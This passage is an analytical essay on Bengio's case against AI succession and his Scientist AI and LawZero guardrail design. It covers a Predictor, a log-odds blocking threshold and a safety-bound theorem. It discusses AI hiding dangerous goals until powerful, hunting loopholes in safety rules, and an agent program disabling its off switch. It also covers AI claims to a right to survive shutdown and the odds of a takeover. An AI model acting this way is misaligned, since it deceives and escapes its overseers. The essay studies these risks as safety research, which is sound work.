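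One difficulty is specifying what the AI must not do. In the July 2024 post, Bengio imagines an AI with a main goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve the goal under every interpretation of the rule, everything works well. If it can't, it will look for an interpretation that lets it achieve the goal, as a powerful company does with the law. A superintelligence would probably find loopholes that its makers had missed, and they might not get many chances to fix the rule.

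A perfect rule would not be enough either. An AI can learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and safety tests but different behaviour in the outside world, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The AI's makers would have no obvious reason to suspect it, because they would have seen it behave well.

Both problems remain even if an AI's makers don't care whether humans survive. An AI told to keep consciousness alive, or to create as much bliss as possible, might fill the planet with machines that report bliss but feel nothing. Faggella therefore needs a solution to misalignment as much as Bengio does.

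A successionist could hope that AIs will inherit human values from human writing, as a researcher at Faggella's symposium seemed to. Bengio and colleagues agree that AIs can pick up human traits by imitation, but these traits include deception and selfishness. They think even ordinary human moral flaws could be a serious danger in an agent with superhuman abilities. Thinking of AIs as our offspring is therefore not very reassuring if they inherit these flaws.

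The argument fails only against someone who values only intelligence, because even a misaligned superintelligence would have what that person values. Bengio and colleagues mention people who come close to this view and care relatively little about human flourishing. Sutton does not seem to be one of them, because he appeals to the continuity of human understanding and consciousness, and an AI that only protected its own reward might preserve neither.

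### The genie and the bottle

Sutton also argues that nobody can prevent succession, so people might as well prepare for it. Bengio concedes in his July 2024 post that the genie is "possibly out of the bottle", because researchers may already have found most of the principles behind human-level AI. But he denies that commercial and geopolitical competition must therefore determine what happens next. In the FAQ he compares the situation to climate change, where activists keep working after some harm has been done because they can still reduce the rest.

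He also thinks countries might control AI by treaty, even if Sutton is right in his first premise that no single authority exists. A treaty needs a common interest and a way to check that everyone is complying. Bengio considers avoiding extinction a common interest, though governments must first understand the danger. Checking is harder because AI is mostly software, which its owners can easily change or hide. He suggests controlling the hardware. Chipmakers could design the most advanced chips so that owners could not hide them and could run only code approved by an authority that the parties had chosen together. Few companies are involved in making these chips, which gives governments a possible means of control. Bengio admits that the scheme could fail if someone found a way to train AI with far less computing power.

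Over a long enough period, Sutton is still likely to be right. A treaty has to hold every year, because one successful violation may be enough for a takeover. If the chance of a takeover were 2% a year, the average wait would be 50 years. Cutting the chance to 0.2% a year would extend the average wait to 500 years, but a takeover would still be almost certain eventually.

Sutton may therefore be right that succession will come, and Bengio may also be right that resisting it is worthwhile. The extra 450 years would matter a great deal to the people who lived in them. They might also give researchers time to learn how to build a successor worth having, or people time to become the augmented humans that Sutton's prediction allows. Successionists also have reason to want that time, unless they think any successor would be acceptable.

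### Consciousness and the right to survive

Bengio does not rely on the claim that machines can never be conscious. In the July 2024 post he writes that nobody understands consciousness well, and his argument about danger does not depend on whether AI is conscious. He also co-wrote a paper with the philosopher David Chalmers on identifying signs of consciousness in AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* calls seminal. Hinton goes further and calls AIs "beings like us" in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, although the article describes him as an outlier. Hinton still fears superhuman AI, as Bengio does, so someone can believe that AIs are conscious without welcoming succession.

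A conscious AI might have a moral claim to go on existing. Bengio and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino addressed this problem in "Illusions of AI consciousness", published in *Science* in September 2025. They expect that much of the public, and many scientists, may come to believe that AIs are conscious. People might then give AIs rights, and they leave open whether this would be correct. They worry that society has no laws or institutions ready for it. Because an AI can survive indefinitely and copy itself, even a simple principle such as one person, one vote would be difficult to apply.

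Bengio and Elmoznino are especially worried about giving AI systems a legal right to survive, because people might one day need to shut down a whole class of them for safety, and such a right could make that harder. They compare this with nuclear disarmament, which is already difficult even though nobody thinks bombs have rights. They recommend building AI that seems and works more like a tool and less like a conscious agent, at least until people understand these problems better.

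*On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, gives a sympathetic reply on behalf of AIs that might deserve moral consideration. It enthusiastically endorses their recommendation but expresses less concern about self-preservation in general. People want to survive too, and most do not try to control everyone who might threaten them. When a person is dangerous, others may use only as much force as the threat requires. For example, they may quarantine someone with an infectious disease, but they may not kill an attacker who poses a minor threat and could be disarmed. If an AI had morally important interests, the same limit would apply to how people could control it.

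Meditations on Digital Minds adds that refusing AI rights is also dangerous. A misaligned AI with no right to survive might be less willing to cooperate, a point close to Sutton's argument about slaves. If the AI were conscious, refusing it rights could also be severe mistreatment. Making AI seem less conscious would not by itself remove much of the danger, because dangerous self-preservation goals can arise in other ways.

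These objections are fair, but they count more against a blanket refusal of rights than against Bengio's recommendation. If people would have to restrain a dangerous AI gently, they have another reason not to create one. And a tool with no will of its own could not be a slave in Sutton's sense. The recommendation is less helpful for agents that already exist, some of which might turn out to be conscious. Switching off such an agent need not mean killing it, since operators can save a copy and restart it when they know how to do so safely. A right to be preserved this way would conflict much less with human safety than a right to keep running.

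### A kind successor that most people accept

Some successionists think humans should accept being replaced by AI if it is conscious. Faggella's interview with the British astrophysicist Martin Rees for The Trajectory is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". A harder case for Bengio would be a successor that people had shown to be conscious and kind, and that most people had agreed to accept.

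Kindness would answer the balance-of-power argument, because a kind AI would not break a bargain as soon as it could win. Proof of its consciousness and values would answer the worry about training, but would be very hard to obtain. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI weaker than people would have reason to hide dangerous goals until it was strong enough to act on them. Good behaviour before it had power would therefore be weak evidence of its behaviour afterwards. Meditations on Digital Minds raises a similar difficulty about consciousness, since AI systems and their developers would have an incentive to imitate its signs. The AI's kindness would also have to last. If it built more intelligent versions of itself, it would face the problem that Bengio says people have not solved.

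Even if most people accepted replacement, the minority who refused would not have consented. Bengio calls people's ability to control their own future a human right, and a majority cannot ordinarily vote away other people's rights. A kind successor might let the dissenters live as they liked, and humanity would then continue, though probably with less power. If everyone else freely chose to have no children and left the world to AI, it is hard to see who would not have consented.

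Bengio's arguments from danger and consent no longer apply here, so anyone who still objects must hold that human survival, or human control, matters in itself. Bengio and colleagues ask whether people want to build their peers or superiors, or technology that serves them, but they argue for technology that serves people mainly on the grounds that the alternative is dangerous. One could defend the remaining objection by saying that people may care about humanity as parents care about their own children, without believing that other children are worth less. Faggella would probably reply that such loyalty cannot justify giving up much richer forms of experience. Better evidence about AI would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about value.

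Bengio and Elmoznino's recommendation is provisional, so it does not rule out such a successor forever. The Trajectory published Bengio's conversation with Faggella in March 2024 under a similarly qualified title, "Why We Shouldn't Blast Off to AGI Just Yet". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match a human expert at nearly any cognitive task.

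## Scientist AI and LawZero as the alternative to building successors

As an alternative to building successors, Bengio proposes Scientist AI, a system that would have the understanding that makes AI useful but no goals. If such a system could help people find cures and test theories, they would have less reason to create an agent that might one day replace them. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

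### From the 2023 post to the 2025 plan

In *AI Scientists*, a blog post he published in May 2023 and has since revised, Bengio proposes an AI modeled on a physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. The AI would study the scientific literature and other data and propose theories to explain them, and people would decide what to do with the theories. Because the AI would not act in the world, people could benefit from it without first solving the alignment problem.

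The post divides the work between two neural networks. The first, which Bengio calls the AI Scientist and considers the safest kind of AI, generates theories, favouring those that are more probable given the data. The second learns from the first to answer questions. He calls it the AI Agent because somebody could ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the answers.

By February 2025, Bengio and colleagues had developed the idea into a research plan that proposed three uses for Scientist AI. It could help human scientists, particularly in medicine, serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the predicted risk of harm is too high, and help researchers build superintelligence more safely than they could with agents. In an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) likewise presented AI without agency as a possible first step towards safe agents.

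So Bengio objects to building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, not to superintelligence as such. Faggella might even welcome the last of the three uses as a step towards a worthy successor. If it worked, people would still have to decide whether to build a successor, but with better knowledge.

### How the Predictor learns

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. Its core is the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true given the evidence. Unlike today's chatbots, the Predictor would learn to explain human writing rather than imitate it, so that it does not pick up the writers' goals.

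This requires labelling the training text. A sentence X by author A goes into the data as "A wrote X", with its source and date, and the Predictor has to judge separately whether X is true. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as facts. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company stating that its product is safe, which would be recorded only as the company's claim.

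To settle such questions, the Predictor aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement should have after one starts from a prior probability and takes account of all the evidence. Suppose half of all comparable products are safe, and companies call their products safe 95% of the time when they are and 80% of the time when they are not. The posterior probability that this product is safe is then

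(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80)

or about 54%. The company's word has hardly changed the estimate. If the product also passes an independent test that 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones pass, the posterior rises to about 91%.

The real Predictor would have to do this for a vast number of statements at once. Nobody can calculate that exactly, so a neural network would approximate it. Another trained model, the Explainer, would suggest intermediate statements that might help, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge whether a theorem is true. Whenever somebody has made a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its suggestions. The Predictor should then learn about truth even in subjects where nearly all the evidence is what people have said. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because facts usually explain what people write better than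 other people's writing does, but they treat it as an assumption that needs testing.

Training rewards the Predictor for matching the posterior on a fixed set of data, never for the effects of its predictions. Developers may later add observed effects to the data for a new Predictor, but only as further evidence, and they may not use those effects to choose between Predictors. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break this rule.

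Bengio and colleagues also express the rule as a mathematical symmetry. In a simplified version of their example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and publishing a forecast of a step makes that step more likely. A Predictor with a hidden goal could use its forecasts to steer the marker towards +5. But nothing in the evidence favours right over left, so a Predictor that satisfies the symmetry must treat −5 as it treats +5, and cannot steer the marker to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the marker towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry excludes many hidden goals but not all. The symmetry also applies strictly only to the training process, because a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly make errors that favour one side.

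Self-fulfilling forecasts are another difficulty. If publishing a forecast of a bank run frightens depositors, forecasts of 5% and 90% might each prove accurate once published, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them. The design leaves this choice to the scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. The 2025 plan also proposed asking the AI about an imaginary world in which it does not exist, so that its answer could not affect the outcome.

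### How the guardrail decides

To decide whether to block an action, the guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm if the system acts with the chance if it does nothing. It measures the difference in log-odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The guardrail blocks the action when

log-odds of harm if it acts − log-odds of harm if it does not ≥ α

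where α is a threshold that people choose. If acting raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds rise from about −6.9 to −4.6, an increase of 2.3. A threshold of 1 blocks the action.

A threshold of 1 blocks anything that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more, which makes the rule strict when harm is unlikely and lenient when it is likely. It would block an action that raised the risk from one in a million to three in a million but allow one that raised it from 10% to 20%, because that increases the log-odds by only 0.8. The 2023 post suggested a limit on the probability of harm itself, which would catch this case. But if the risk were already above the limit, that rule would block even actions that made people safer.

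Small risks can also add up. Suppose each of five actions raises the log-odds of the same harm by 0.5. Each would pass the guardrail's check, but if their effects add, they would raise the risk from 0.1% to about 1.2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the combined effect of everything the system does, but developers would still have to show that the guardrail keeps the system within it.

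The rule works best where doing nothing is safe. An agent halfway through updating a hospital's computers, for example, might have no safe way to stop. The rule could then approve a dangerous action only because stopping was about as dangerous. Bengio and his co-authors say such cases need a separate analysis and a cautious default action.

### What the safety bound proves

A guardrail also depends on the Predictor behind it. By bad luck, training might produce one that underestimates harm in just the cases that would let a catastrophe through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem is

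P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two factors, they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the Bayesian posterior.

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band.

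If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, then the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands cannot exceed this either. The theorem assumes that some finite C_bad exists. The bound is reassuring only if both factors are small, which the authors argue but do not prove. They also say that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice.

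They argue that, for R_shell, serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20000. But a neural network's mistakes are seldom independent. A Predictor that had learned that flattery is harmless might get most of those turns wrong for the same reason, and if 1% of Predictors had learned this, the share that made all 10,000 mistakes could be near 1%. The authors warn that the theorem does not assume independence, and that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors are easy for a network to make.

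As for C_bad, they argue that training never rewards danger and so could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but it depends on how large networks learn. They suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones, which could refute the claim that they are rare if it found many, but could not prove it.

The same paper has a simpler result that does not need these assumptions. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior. If a guardrail using the exact posterior would be adequate, the system becomes safe in the limit. This supports the 2025 plan's claim that Scientist AI gets safer with more computing power. But a real system would not reach the limit, and even the exact posterior would miss any hazard that the evidence did not reveal.

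The theorem covers only danger that arises within a single Predictor. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. The paper specifies what the labelling of text must achieve but does not give a finished method for doing it.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

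The omission of agents matters because almost anyone could build one from a good Predictor. A short program could list possible actions, query the Predictor for how likely each is to achieve a goal, carry out the one most likely to succeed, report the result, and repeat. In the 2023 post, Bengio concedes that the question-answering network could direct actions this way if each question contained a goal and the latest observations.

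Such a program could develop dangerous instrumental goals even if every answer from the Predictor were honest. Suppose somebody tells the program to keep a factory running for a year. The Predictor might correctly estimate that success is more likely if nobody can switch the program off, and the program would disable its off switch. The Predictor's lack of memory between questions would not help much, since the program could include the whole history in each new question.

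Bengio replies that the agency would at least be visible. People could read the program's goal in its code, which they cannot do when the goal is inside a neural network, and the guardrail would check each action before the program took it. Bengio and colleagues list escape from human oversight among the harms a guardrail could protect against, so it should stop the program from disabling its off switch.

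This is a real improvement on current agents, but it brings back the problem, which Bengio raised in 2024, that an AI with a goal will look for loopholes in its safety rules. The 2026 paper concedes that a definition of harm that could withstand this would arguably already solve the alignment problem. It says its own definition does not need to be perfect, because the definition affects only the guardrail and the paper's analysis. That is fair for a Predictor on its own, but a program that tries thousands of actions until one passes the guardrail is searching for loopholes, and it will also tend to find the rare questions on which the Predictor is overconfident.

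The reply offers even less protection against malicious use. Anyone with a copy of the Predictor could delete the guardrail and give the model any goal. A successionist could use it as the mind of the successor that Bengio hopes to avoid, so Bengio would have to protect a powerful Predictor about as carefully as a powerful agent.

### Competition and the cost of building it

Companies without bad intentions might still prefer agents, because customers often want an AI to finish a job and an agent can learn from its own attempts. Scientist AI would also be expensive, because its developers would have to label enormous amounts of text and train the Predictor on it from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model.

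Bengio and colleagues answer that, with the same data and computing power, the Predictor could in principle predict as well as an ordinary language model, though they have not shown this by experiment. The 2025 plan adds that probabilities are enough to design good scientific experiments, so research would not need agents. The guardrail may be the better answer to competition, because a company could add one to the agents it already sells. But if the guardrail often blocked useful work, a competing company would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking.

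LawZero, which has to find out how much of this works, started in June 2025 with US$30 million from donors. That August, it announced a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025). The grant brought the total to more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*.

Government money followed in 2026. Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) reports that the countries' February declaration named LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation, but mentions no sum. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two governments would provide up to CAN$300 million. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will help set up an office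 in Berlin and a partnership for computing power in Canada. In an open letter that October, Bengio put the commitment at more than $200 million, which is consistent with LawZero's figure if he meant US dollars. He also said that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more, so the present sum probably won't pay for everything he wants to build.

There is little experimental support for the design so far. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves the testing of its main assumptions to future work. It does cite an experiment by members of the same team, which found that language models can recognise certain kinds of random noise that researchers add to their internal activity. The authors take this as a sign that a model might be able to tell when it is in training. But the experiment tested existing models, so it helps explain why people might want an alternative but doesn't show that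 this design works. The authors suggest a cheaper first test, in which researchers would retrain an existing language model on labelled text and see whether it became safer and more accurate.

### Stopping other people from building successors

Bengio concedes in the 2023 post that even if Scientist AI worked perfectly, somebody else could still build a successor. A reader of *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"* thought the proposal worth promoting if it prevented accidents, but objected that hostile states could develop their own AI. The reader concluded that the United States should protect itself by having superior AI. If rival governments all reasoned this way, they would be in the race Bengio wants to stop.

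Bengio's own answer is to regulate the people who build AI. His 2023 post suggests banning powerful autonomous systems unless their makers prove them safe. In September 2025, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*, he told the Security Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. He returned to the Council with a fuller proposal on 23 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. He wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it and again before deploying it. He also called for licences, compulsory liability insurance, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design.

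These measures would also help Scientist AI compete. A company that had to insure its agents against catastrophe might find a good guardrail cheaper than the premiums. Insurance works less well for the worst cases, since no insurer could pay for the loss of human control, and a company that expected everyone to die would have little reason to fear a lawsuit. Preventing those cases would therefore depend mostly on licences and proof of safety.

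Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked governments at the meeting for safeguards, and that Britain promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". US opposition is a serious obstacle to such rules. Other countries could still agree on rules among themselves, but these would not bind several of the leading developers in the United States, where they are based.

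Two weeks later, Bengio wrote that he did not expect sufficient regulation in time. In his open letter, he asks employees of the leading AI companies who truly prioritise safety to leave. He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described colleagues as resigned to the race. Employees who think nobody can stop the race have accepted an argument similar to Sutton's view that nobody can prevent succession. Bengio replies that they and their employers have a choice.

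He admits there are good reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also has an interest in their leaving, since he tells his readers that organisations like LawZero lack "time, and people like you". Their departure could help LawZero and pressure their employers, but it could also put less cautious people in charge of the most powerful systems. Bengio's guardrail can protect people only if the companies that run the agents install it, and someone inside may have to argue for it.
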